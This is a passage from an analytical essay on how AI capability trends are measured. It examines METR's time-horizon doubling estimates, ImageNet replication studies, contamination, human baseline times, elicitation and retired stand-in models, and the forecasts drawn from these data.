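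This is better evidence than the first test, and it depends less on old models. Only one added model, GPT-3.5, extends the index series here back to March 2022. The September table needs no models from before 2023, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6. But progress among the other models also sped up. Their best score rose by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then by about 6 in the seven months to September 2024. Some of the faster progress therefore came before reasoning models, unless GPT-4's early lead explains the slow first year.

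Agreement between the index and METR's horizons is also weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a shared measurement artefact could explain the acceleration in both. Scores can show that GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 and GPT-4 ahead of GPT-3.5, but a claim of acceleration also depends on the relative size of the two steps, which varies with the assumed curve and the links between benchmarks. The two series are also less independent than they were, because Epoch AI now lists METR's horizons among the benchmarks in the index.

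The trend could partly be an artefact of developers training towards well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked this on benchmarks from 2024 onwards. Models came out only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Heavy training towards reported benchmarks therefore seems unlikely to account for most of the recent rise. Nobody has done the same check on the old benchmarks that determine the scores of models released before GPT-4.

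### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 could add

Anyone can still run GPT-2 on the 13 old tests, and its score would extend the trend line back almost three years before Gopher. A score based on only a few scattered results could be very uncertain, as OPT-1.3B suggests. This Meta model from 2022 is close in size to the largest GPT-2, and the Epoch AI table gives it a score of 50 with an interval of 10 to 119, the top of which matches GPT-3.5's score.

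GPT-2's score could determine whether progress appears to have sped up. If GPT-2 scored 50, the rise from GPT-2 to Claude 3 Opus would average about 15 points a year, the same as the pace since April 2024. If it scored 85, the rise would average about 8 points a year, and the pace since April 2024 would again be nearly double. Both scores are well inside an interval like OPT-1.3B's.

A full set of scores should narrow a model's interval. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B's interval shrank from 67 points to 31 between Epoch's two tables, but 31 points is still about two years of recent progress. GPT-3 should be easier to place on the index because it is further from the floor, but its original version is no longer available.

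GPT-2's distance from GPT-4 also depends on the models that link them, so testing GPT-2 alone wouldn't be enough. LLaMA and other open models from 2022 and 2023 could provide that link. The smaller models should score below the ceiling on the old tests, and the larger ones should score above the floor on some harder tests. Their weights are public, so one team could run them all with the same prompts and replace the scattered developer reports at the old end of the index.

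## How choosing tasks in hindsight can tilt a trend

More tests of GPT-2 would make its score more precise, but a precise score can still be misleading if the tests suit old models better than new ones, or the reverse. This is hard to check with language models because hardly any tasks can distinguish both GPT-2 from GPT-3 and o1 from o3. Image recognition provides a clearer example. Researchers rebuilt a famous test years later, ran old and new models on both versions, and estimated how much of the difference in scores came from how the new images were chosen.

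### The rebuilt ImageNet test

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, such as goldfish, throne and school bus. It became the standard test for image classifiers (programs that assign a category to a picture) after the neural network AlexNet won its 2012 contest. For years afterwards, researchers tuned their models against the same 50,000 test images, so some of the apparent progress might have applied only to those images.

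In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new version of the ImageNet test. They gathered photographs from Flickr, which the original team had also used, that were uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and picked out those that showed a given category. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the category. Recht and colleagues then chose ten new photographs per category, matching the selection frequencies of the original test as closely as they could.

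The models scored lower on the new photographs, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues estimated that the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. The ranking hardly changed, though. AlexNet came 64th on both tests, and the model that led the original test came third on the new one.

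Models also improved at least as much on the new test as on the old one. Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19). If later models had mostly learned the peculiarities of the old photographs, their lead over earlier models would have shrunk on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate how a harder test can leave progress intact. Suppose the difficulty of the photographs follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. Then

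accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the one in METR's formula. Harder photographs raise μ, which lowers the value inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier, so the distances between classifiers stay the same. Those distances change only if difficulty becomes more or less spread out.

If we invert Φ, AlexNet and the best model are 0.79 units apart on the old test and 0.74 on the new one. Progress between them therefore looks 6% slower on the new photographs, although it looks 7% faster in percentage points. The comparison using Φ is the closer parallel to METR's horizons, which also come from an S-shaped curve, but the change is small on either scale.

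The researchers' choice of photographs had a far larger effect on the level of the scores. They built two further tests from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. Accuracy averaged 3.2 points below the original test on photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points above it on the ten most-picked photographs in each category. The choice of sampling rule could therefore move scores by about 14 points, roughly the full range of scores among the neural networks after AlexNet.

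### Why the matched photographs were still harder

The drop of nearly 12 points was puzzling because the selection frequencies of the old and new photographs seemed to match. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to random variation in the workers' judgements.

Suppose someone has a pile of trick coins that always land heads, and looks for matching coins in an ordinary pile by tossing each one ten times. About one ordinary coin in a thousand will land heads every time and look like a trick coin, but its next toss is still fifty-fifty. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of things picked for an extreme result on a noisy measurement to be less extreme when measured again.

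Only about ten workers had judged each photograph. The original images had already been filtered once, while the Flickr pool still contained many poor examples. A Flickr photograph picked by seven or eight out of ten workers was therefore more likely than an original image with the same score to be a mediocre picture that had scored well by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, but Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%, respectively. Repeating the original matching with five workers per photograph instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14, as the explanation predicts.

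After correction for this bias, 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The selection of photographs accounted for the other 8.1. The correction also lowered the slope between old and new accuracy from 1.13 (± 0.05) to 1.01 (± 0.09), so a one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about one point on the new one. The selection error had lowered the average model's score by about eight points but changed the measured rate of progress by only about a tenth.

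### The same photographs with better labels

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues kept the old photographs and replaced the labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even if the picture shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard. Some categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same. About 29% of the relabelled pictures had several objects or several synonymous labels.

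To find better labels, Beyer and colleagues collected suggestions from 19 models and chose six models whose suggestions covered nearly all the labels experts had accepted. Five people then judged each suggested label on the 24,889 pictures where at least one of these six models disagreed with ImageNet. Under the new score, a model is correct if it gives any accepted label.

The rate of progress changed much more than it had on the rebuilt test. Among the less accurate half of the models, each point gained on the old labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the more accurate half, which were generally newer, it corresponded to only 0.51 points. Recent improvement was therefore about half as large when measured with the better labels.

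Some of it came from models learning which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use, which the newer models had learned better. For example, most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. The older VGG16 matched it 60% of the time, and two of the leading models matched it 71% of the time.

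Recht and colleagues had found no such loss among later models. This may be partly because they did not test some of the newest models in Beyer and colleagues' study, but their method probably matters too. They repeated ImageNet's labelling procedure, so a model that had learned to answer "desktop computer" would have been rewarded for it on the new photographs as well. A test rebuilt with the same procedure can reveal adaptation to particular questions, but not to the procedure itself.

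### How much a tilt changes the doubling time

Every ImageNet model was scored on the same test, so an error in choosing photographs affected both old and new models. METR's trend is more vulnerable to errors in choosing tasks, because the time horizons of GPT-2 and o3 depend on different tasks.

Two models are enough to see the effect. METR's figures put GPT-2 at 2 seconds and o3 at 110 minutes, which is 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, or one every 193 days. If GPT-2's horizon is too long by a factor a, and o3's is too long by a factor c, the corrected doubling time in days is

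2,253 / (11.7 + log₂ a − log₂ c)

Suppose the short tasks are four times too easy for models, so GPT-2's true horizon is half a second, and the long tasks are twice too hard, so o3's is 220 minutes. The first error adds two doublings and the second adds one, which makes 14.7 doublings in the same period, or one about every 153 days. If both errors are reversed, there are only 8.7 doublings, or one every 259 days. If the short and long tasks are off by the same factor in the same direction, the errors cancel, and the doubling time stays at 193 days however large that factor is.

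METR fits its line through 12 models, which changes the calculation. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that starts from METR's fitted value of 207 days and uses the models' release dates.

| Assumed error | GPT-2 and o3 only (days) | All 12 models (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 193 | 207 |
| GPT-2's true horizon is 0.5 seconds | 165 | 186 |
| GPT-2's true horizon is 3 seconds | 203 | 214 |
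| Short tasks four times too easy | 165 | 168 |
| Short tasks four times too easy, long tasks twice too hard | 153 | 154 |
| Short tasks four times too hard, long tasks twice too easy | 259 | 318 |

The table mostly supports the argument in METR's January note that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds. The two values give doubling times that differ by 38 days using only GPT-2 and o3, but by 28 days in the full regression. Both regression estimates fall within METR's interval of 166 to 240 days.

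But adding models gives little protection against an error that they share. A fault in the short tasks would also affect GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. When all three early models shift together, the other nine no longer dilute the error much, and the doubling time falls to 168 days. If the long tasks are wrong as well, every later model shifts too, and the full regression can change by more than the two-point estimate. This calculation is simplified, because a real error would not shift every model in a group equally.

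### Tasks that GPT-2 could pass

If SWAA's writers had GPT-2 and GPT-3 in mind and favoured questions that a weak language model might get right, the tasks would be too easy for their length. The early models' time horizons would then be too long and the trend too flat, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

Human completion time limits this kind of selection only if it predicts difficulty well among the short tasks. A LessWrong user, chelsea 1, calculated an R² of 0.27 for SWAA alone, so length accounts for about a quarter of the variation in success among these tasks. The figure is low partly because the tasks span such a narrow range of lengths. (For RE-Bench, where every task takes about eight hours, it is 0.01, which is uninformative for the same reason.) Still, with a relationship this weak in SWAA, GPT-2 could score quite differently on two reasonable sets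 of five-second tasks.

No second team has written short software tasks without GPT-2 in mind. If GPT-2 did much worse on such tasks, that would be good evidence that the choice of tasks tilted the trend.

### Tasks that current models fail

METR's preference for tasks just beyond current models could also bias the other end of the trend. In an extreme case, suppose a team has a pool of two-hour tasks, half of which a current model can solve, and keeps only the ones the model fails. The model scores zero, although its horizon on the whole pool is two hours. Its measured horizon is therefore too short, and growth up to that point looks too slow.

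The next model then benefits from the filter even if it is no better. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. With that correlation, another model that also solves half the pool would solve about 13.5% of the filtered tasks, because the filter didn't use its failures. On a chart, this would look like progress. The true effect would probably be larger, because much of the correlation comes from all models passing very short tasks and failing very long ones, and the tasks in this pool are all the same length.

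A filter of this kind therefore makes growth look too slow before the tasks were chosen and too fast afterwards. Regression to the mean adds to this distortion if the team tries each task only a few times, because some of the failures will be bad luck, just as some of the Flickr photographs had lucky scores.

Kwa and colleagues give two examples of benchmarks whose makers filtered the problems against the best language models of the time: HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test from 2019, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from 2025. HellaSwag is one of the old tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's formula can account for a benchmark's overall difficulty, but it has no term for a test that is especially hard for models from one year. If the filtering lowered scores most for models of GPT-2's generation, growth just after 2019 would look too fast on HellaSwag.

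METR's selection is much milder. Kwa and colleagues write that HCAST's makers aimed for realistic tasks rather than tasks as hard as possible for current AI. METR also says it tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models. Any remaining bias should make models from 2023 and early 2024 look too weak, because they were current when people were writing many of the tasks. That would flatten the trend before GPT-4 and steepen it afterwards. It might also help explain why GPT-4's horizon fell when METR enlarged its task set in 2026, although METR hasn't tested this.

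Some choices favoured recent models instead. Most HCAST tasks need no vision, because current models are better with text. All the tasks have automatic scoring, and few penalise a single mistake. METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness", based on 16 features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The preference for tidy tasks therefore seems to have raised recent horizons more than it steepened the trend. This comparison can't include models from before 2023, so it can't rule out a tilt between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

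### Why contamination favours later models

A model trained in 2024 may have had a task published in 2023, along with its solution, in its training data, but GPT-2 can't have. When researchers run old models on newer public tasks, this contamination can raise the newer models' scores but not the older models' scores, making the trend look too steep and the doubling time too short.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of the contributor's own task, which dates from April 2024, so models before GPT-4o could not have trained on it. HCAST grades its tasks by how private they are. Some have never left METR, some are online without a solution, and some are online with one, including a group whose solutions look especially easy to memorise. The contributor notes that even a "fully private" task may have leaked without METR's knowledge.

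Witkin makes the best-known version of this criticism in *Against the METR graph*. Of HCAST's tasks, 64 (about 34%) have public solutions. METR's chart used only part of HCAST, so Witkin tried to find out which tasks it included. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families. Eleven of those 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. These 21 families are 60% of the ones he checked, though the share of individual tasks may differ because families vary in size.

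A public solution doesn't prove that a model memorised it. For a rough worst case, suppose that a third of HCAST tasks had public solutions and that o3 passed all of these from memory. Since o3 passed 65% of HCAST overall, it would have passed just under half of the remaining tasks, which is 17 or 18 points lower. Between the first GPT-4 and o3, HCAST scores rose by about 10 points per doubling of the horizon, so a drop of that size would shorten o3's horizon by nearly two doublings.

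Removing two doublings lengthens the doubling time from 193 days to 233 between GPT-2 and o3, and from 176 days to about 325 between GPT-4 and o3. This calculation overstates the tilt because it assumes that GPT-4 had memorised nothing, but it shows that contamination can distort the short recent trend much more than the long one.

The contributor reran METR's analysis using only private tasks. The first attempt pushed back the projected date for AI to manage month-long tasks by about a decade, but it had also dropped SWAA, and with it every model before GPT-4. After METR staff pointed this out, the contributor put SWAA back, and the date moved by only half a year. When the analysis used only models since GPT-4o, the date moved by two years.

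In a reply under the post, Kwa found a doubling time of roughly eight months with the private tasks, SWAA and RE-Bench, compared with seven months in the paper. Contamination would produce a change in that direction, but the difference is well within the noise because only 32 of the 170 tasks counted as fully private. Kwa estimated that using only those 32 tasks, without SWAA, would make the error bars on the slope 6.9 times as wide. With so few tasks, it was hard to tell whether longer tasks were harder among tasks under an hour.

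This check makes it unlikely that contamination had a very large effect on the six-year trend, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Later models may also have trained on similar tasks without seeing these exact ones, and removing public tasks would not reveal that.

### Human times that are wrong only for long tasks

Witkin considers contamination a minor problem compared with METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans. Each task has only about three successful attempts, mostly by people from METR employees' professional networks. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and only the fastest person on a task earned the bonus for speed. Witkin argues that most people therefore earned more by working slowly.

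Kwa and colleagues describe a different incentive. Because METR wanted successful attempts, its payments encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Both accounts could be true if people who expected to succeed took their time and the others quit.

If hourly pay did slow people down, it would have made the trend steeper as well as higher. METR timed its own staff on the short SWAA tasks, so only the times for the longer tasks would be inflated. Later models' horizons would then be too long, and METR's estimate of the doubling time would be too short.

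Witkin makes a similar argument about expertise. A specialist might finish a supposedly long task in a fraction of the recorded time, but can't save much on a task of a few seconds. METR's answer, in the January note, is that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would hardly affect the doubling time. (The note answers critics in general and doesn't name Witkin. He says METR had not commented on his arguments by the time of publication.)

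Whether METR is right depends on the size of the error. The gap between the baseliners and the staff who maintained METR's code was 5- to 18-fold. If o3's horizon were too long by a factor of 5 and GPT-2's were correct, the doubling time between them would be 241 days instead of 193. With a factor of 18, it would be 300 days, a substantial change. Those factors are probably too large to apply here, because the maintainers knew that particular code as well as having more relevant expertise.

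The same experiment offers weak evidence against Witkin's pattern. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81, about 16 times as long. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a baseliner 113, less than 6 times as long, although the baseliner's solution still needed changes. The shorter task's time was inflated more, which would make the trend too flat, but two fixes are far too few to establish a pattern in either direction.

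Estimated completion times are another weakness for long tasks. Nobody completed the contributor's task under METR's timing rules, so METR relied mainly on hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the reported time was longer. METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The trend barely changed when the contributor reran it without any tasks whose times were estimated, probably because models failed most of them. Errors in the estimates will matter more as models begin to pass such tasks. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has warned that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

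Witkin is also right that METR's published confidence interval leaves out uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Kwa and colleagues added random errors to these times in a separate check, but that check can't show the effect of an error shared by all the long tasks.

A reader objected in the comments at Transformer, which published an edited version of the essay, that the graph must contain some information. Witkin replied that it shouldn't change anyone's mind at all, except perhaps that of someone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering at all. He also dismissed the graph's agreement with other benchmarks, because many of them also use tidy tasks and guesses of how long tasks take humans, and AI companies train heavily for them.

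His point about shared errors is good, and the ImageNet labels are an example, but "zero" goes too far. To cancel the measured growth between GPT-2 and o3, the errors at the two ends would have to differ by a factor of 3,300, or almost twelve doublings. The errors considered here are worth between one and about four doublings, and some of them bias the trend in opposite directions. A METR author who answered the contributor was most confident that there is some exponential trend, less confident of the precise doubling time, and least confident of any exact horizon. The evidence on task selection supports that order.

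## Prompting, tools and stand-ins for retired models

A retrospective score also depends on the prompt, tools and number of attempts researchers give the old model. For GPT-3, METR had to choose a substitute model. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model's best performance. Better elicitation of old models raises the early end of a trend line and makes it flatter, while better elicitation of new models makes it steeper.

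### Three measures of an old model's ability

GPT-3 came out in May 2020. In January 2022, researchers at Google published step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains a few problems with worked solutions, and the model then writes out its own working before it answers. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, so it can fail at a problem with several steps if it has to answer at once. Writing down intermediate results lets it use them in the next step. The technique made large models much better at mathematics word problems without changing the models.

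GPT-3 can therefore get quite different scores on the same word problems. Its release-day ability is what users could get from it in 2020, mostly by asking for the answer directly. Its ability with current prompts is higher because testers now know to ask the model to show its working. Its fine-tuned ability would be its score after further training on a smaller set of examples, such as thousands of solved word problems.

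A trend plotted against release date should show what each model could do when it was released. Readers take a point at May 2020 to mean that people had this much ability available in May 2020. If the test uses a prompting technique discovered in 2022, the 2020 score is too high for that reading, and progress over the next two years looks too slow.

Current prompts are a reasonable choice because they come closer to showing what a model could do all along, which matters to anyone worried about misuse of the model years after its release. Release-day ability is also hard to reconstruct, since nobody ran today's tasks in 2020. The best a researcher can do is limit the test to techniques published by then and treat the score with current prompts as a rough upper limit. Fine-tuned ability is better suited to comparing what different models gained from their original training, once all of them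 have been fine-tuned for the test.

### An experiment that prepared every model equally

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much "training on the test task" matters. They use the term for any use of knowledge about a kind of test while training a model, such as adding exam-style questions to the training data. This differs from contamination because the model need not have seen the test's own questions.

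Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers divided them at November 2023 because, in technical reports from late 2023 onwards, developers began to mention practices such as putting instruction data into the main training run. Moving the cut-off by a few months made no important difference.

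Newer models often use more computation, so a plain comparison of averages would be unfair. The researchers instead fitted this formula:

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here A is a model's accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. c is the value of log C above which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage over older models with the same compute.

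Then they fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. For the multiple-choice tests they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 examples from two other collections of mathematics problems. They trained each model for three passes through the data. The table gives the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

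| Benchmark | Before equal fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, school-level questions, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, sentence completion, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining gaps is statistically significant. The gaps shrank because the older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some that had scored at chance gained more than ten points.

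Testers usually score ARC Challenge and HellaSwag by calculating which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, without showing it the list of options. With this method, newer and older models differed by at most 1.2 points. The large gaps appeared only when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one. On MMLU, they switched from listing the options to scoring the answers as continuations, and the gap fell to 0.8 points. So at equal compute, the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't know noticeably more. This also makes memorised test questions an unlikely explanation for the gaps.

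As a check, the researchers recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals afterwards reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each test.

The GSM8K results are harder to interpret because there is no second format that separates knowing mathematics from knowing how to take the test. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics, so the newer models may simply have learned more of it. That would still be a difference in training data, but it would also be an improvement for users who need word problems solved.

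### What equal preparation would do to a long trend

The experiment gives a reason to distrust very low scores for old models, because some models that seemed to do no better than guessing mostly lacked practice. Before fine-tuning, models from before November 2023 started to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations of training compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they needed only about one twentieth as much.

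GPT-2 could have the same problem on SWAA, METR's set of one-step tasks, because three of its five task families are multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that smaller models also tend strongly to choose option A, whatever the question. If GPT-2 got some answers wrong for this reason, fine-tuning it on unrelated multiple-choice questions would lengthen its time horizon and flatten the trend. Scoring its answers as continuations might have the same effect without any training. The correction for lucky guesses would instead shorten GPT-2's horizon.

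The rise in scores since 2019 is still real. The experiment compares models with equal compute, but developers of leading models have raised training compute at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, by Kwa and colleagues' estimate. After equal fine-tuning, scores still rose with compute, and the formula fitted them better than before. GPT-4 would keep a very large lead over GPT-2. Equal fine-tuning shrinks the improvement at a fixed amount of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured that improvement by how far models from after November 2023 had raised the best score available at each level of compute, and on MMLU it shrank to a sixth of its earlier size.

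The experiment also provides little evidence about work with tools, because all its tests require fairly short answers and its models predate the first reasoning models. Something similar could still have happened on METR's longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the faster growth since 2024 may come from training models to take many actions in a row, which is practice for the kind of task in HCAST. A GPT-4 fine-tuned on records of successful tool use might have reached a longer horizon than the one on METR's chart. METR's paper reports no test of this kind, and such a test would measure fine-tuned ability that most users in 2023 couldn't have got.

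Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did include GPT-2 in a follow-up study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on the practice examples of each of 24 benchmarks, and called a model's performance after this equal preparation its potential. Rankings by potential agreed much better across benchmarks than rankings by performance "out of the box". The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.52 to 0.76.

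After models were equally fine-tuned, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in their scores. This gives some support to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which describes each model with one number, but the index uses scores from models that were not fine-tuned in this way.

But equal preparation can also favour the newer model. In one question-answering ranking from Zhang and colleagues, the largest GPT-2 came 36th under ordinary testing, ahead of Alibaba's far newer Qwen2-7B in 40th. After equal fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B rose to tenth and GPT-2 fell to 49th. New models can also be badly prepared for a particular test, so fine-tuning would not necessarily flatten every trend.

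### METR's elicitation effort

METR tested the models on SWAA with a few-shot prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that such prompts became the usual way to test language models when GPT-3 was released. The prompt therefore suits GPT-3's release date, but it tests GPT-2 with a method that became standard more than a year after GPT-2's release. If GPT-2's time horizon using release-day methods was 1 second instead of 2, METR's doubling time would fall from 207 days to about 196.

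On the longer tasks, METR used one basic scaffold for most models, including GPT-4. It gives the model Python and Bash commands and, at each step, runs the first command the model proposes. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so METR built different scaffolds for them. In o1's scaffold, the model writes a plan and then proposes six possible next commands, three based on the plan and three that ignore it. The model rates each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the best average rating.

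Kwa and colleagues report that METR also spent two to three engineer-weeks each on repeated adjustments for o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models. They say good elicitation can make a very large difference, and they regard their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models can do.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in the same basic scaffold as GPT-4, so some of the work on that scaffold may have helped other models too. But a scaffold that engineers adjusted while watching one model will probably suit that model best. In 12 of the 31 failed runs that Kwa and colleagues sampled from GPT-4's November 2023 version, the model kept repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. A few weeks of work on the scaffold to catch such loops might have turned some of those failures into successes.

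Since o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both came out in 2024, the extra effort spent on them makes the trend line steeper. The effect of these two models alone is small. If the work doubled both their horizons, removing that advantage would lengthen the six-year doubling time from 207 days to about 213, and the doubling time since 2023 from 172 days to about 180. Extra effort on recent models in general would matter more. If every model from GPT-4o onwards had twice the horizon it would have had with GPT-4's level of effort, the corrected six-year doubling time would be about 234 days.

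Putting more effort into every model wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. One common technique is to let a model try several times and keep the best attempt. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed at least once in five independent tries about 67% of the time, which helps if something can recognise the successful attempt, but a model that never succeeds gains nothing. Kwa and colleagues made fairly little use of such methods. More than 80% of their successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human would have cost, so they could have spent much more, but most of the benefit would have gone to models that already solved some of the tasks.

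GPT-3's trouble with METR's command format is also partly an elicitation problem. The scaffold required the name of a tool in angle brackets, with a matching closing tag, but in one run GPT-3's stand-in wrote the tool's name, an arrow and then the command. A scaffold that accepted more formats could have run the command, though the model probably would have failed most tasks anyway.

### How close the stand-ins are to the originals

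METR ran davinci-002 as a stand-in for GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a stand-in for GPT-3.5, and plotted each at the release date of the model it replaced. Kwa and colleagues justify the substitutions by saying that OpenAI advertises the models as having equivalent performance.

OpenAI's replacement table for the January 2024 withdrawal is weaker support than that, because it was meant to help customers move their applications, which doesn't require the new model to be exactly as good as the old one. The table lists davinci-002 as the replacement for both the original GPT-3, called davinci, and curie, a smaller and weaker GPT-3 model, and one model can't equal both. It also lists gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for models ranging from the small text-ada-001 to text-davinci-003.

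If OpenAI had improved the replacements so that both stand-ins have twice the horizon of the originals, correcting for this would shorten the doubling time over the six years from 207 days to about 196. Correcting for a stand-in weaker than the original would lengthen it. These changes are modest, but they would add to any other error in the early points.

The 2020 GPT-3 paper reports the model's scores on HellaSwag, LAMBADA and other public tests, so someone could check whether davinci-002 matches GPT-3 by running it on the same tests with the same prompts. An exact match would be good evidence that the two models are equivalent on short language tasks, though not on software tasks.

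### Which old models still run in late 2026

That check has probably become impossible for outsiders. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired and retiring models, gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. By 18 November, both had disappeared from OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, as expected if the company kept to its schedule. Microsoft, which also offered OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, had listed shutdown dates of 14 June 2024 for the original davinci and 27 January 2025 for davinci-002. OpenAI says it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for customers after a shutdown, so METR might still be able to negotiate access.

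Without access to the stand-ins, METR can reanalyse its existing results but can't run the one- or two-minute tasks that would improve its estimate for GPT-3.5. The 2020 and 2022 data points may therefore never become more accurate.

OpenAI is retiring later models in the series too. It shut down the first GPT-4 in March 2026 and plans to withdraw o1 on 23 October and o3 and GPT-5 on 11 December. Fine-tuning all the models equally is also becoming harder, because OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers and existing ones can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

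GPT-2, the oldest model in the series, is the easiest to test again. OpenAI published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run it on new tasks, try other prompts or fine-tune it. Other models with public weights could partly fill the gap after GPT-2. The research group EleutherAI finished training one of them, GPT-J-6B, in March 2021, and it is among the 56 models in the fine-tuning experiment. The Pythia models date from 2022. These models were weaker than the best of their day, so they can't replace GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on a chart of the frontier. But researchers could run them on both short and medium-length tasks, which would at least test whether SWAA and HCAST are the right distance apart.

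## What forecasts take from the early data points

A forecast that extends METR's trend line depends on which models the line is fitted to. The line can start with GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-4 in 2023 or the models of 2024, and this choice affects the forecast much more than GPT-2's exact score does. METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time for each starting year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes at the time, so reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would take a 31-fold increase, or about five doublings.

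| Models in the fit | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) | Time to one working month | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 162 to 223 | 2.7 years | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 107 to 161 | 1.8 years | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | none given | 1.2 years | February 2027 |

These dates are a snapshot of January 2026, counted from Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025. (The first interval comes from METR's older test set.)

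Changing GPT-2's horizon from 0.5 to 3 seconds moves the first date by less than five months. Dropping the pre-2023 models moves it by almost eleven months, and also dropping those from 2023 moves it by another seven. The first two intervals don't overlap, so the difference between them probably isn't due to chance in METR's choice of tasks.

### How the three rates have done since January 2026

Later models can be used to test each doubling time. Starting from o3's horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025, each doubling time implies a horizon for any later date. The table gives horizons in hours.

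| Model | Released | Predicted, rate since 2019 | Predicted, rate since 2023 | Predicted, rate since 2024 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 5.7 | 9.6 | 20.3 | about 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 7 | 14 | 34 | 17.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 12 | 29 | 105 | about 40 |

The measured values are all between the predictions of the two faster rates. They imply that the horizon has doubled about every 116 days since o3. The predictions from the rate since 2019 were too low every time, even though they started from o3, which was already above the long trend line.

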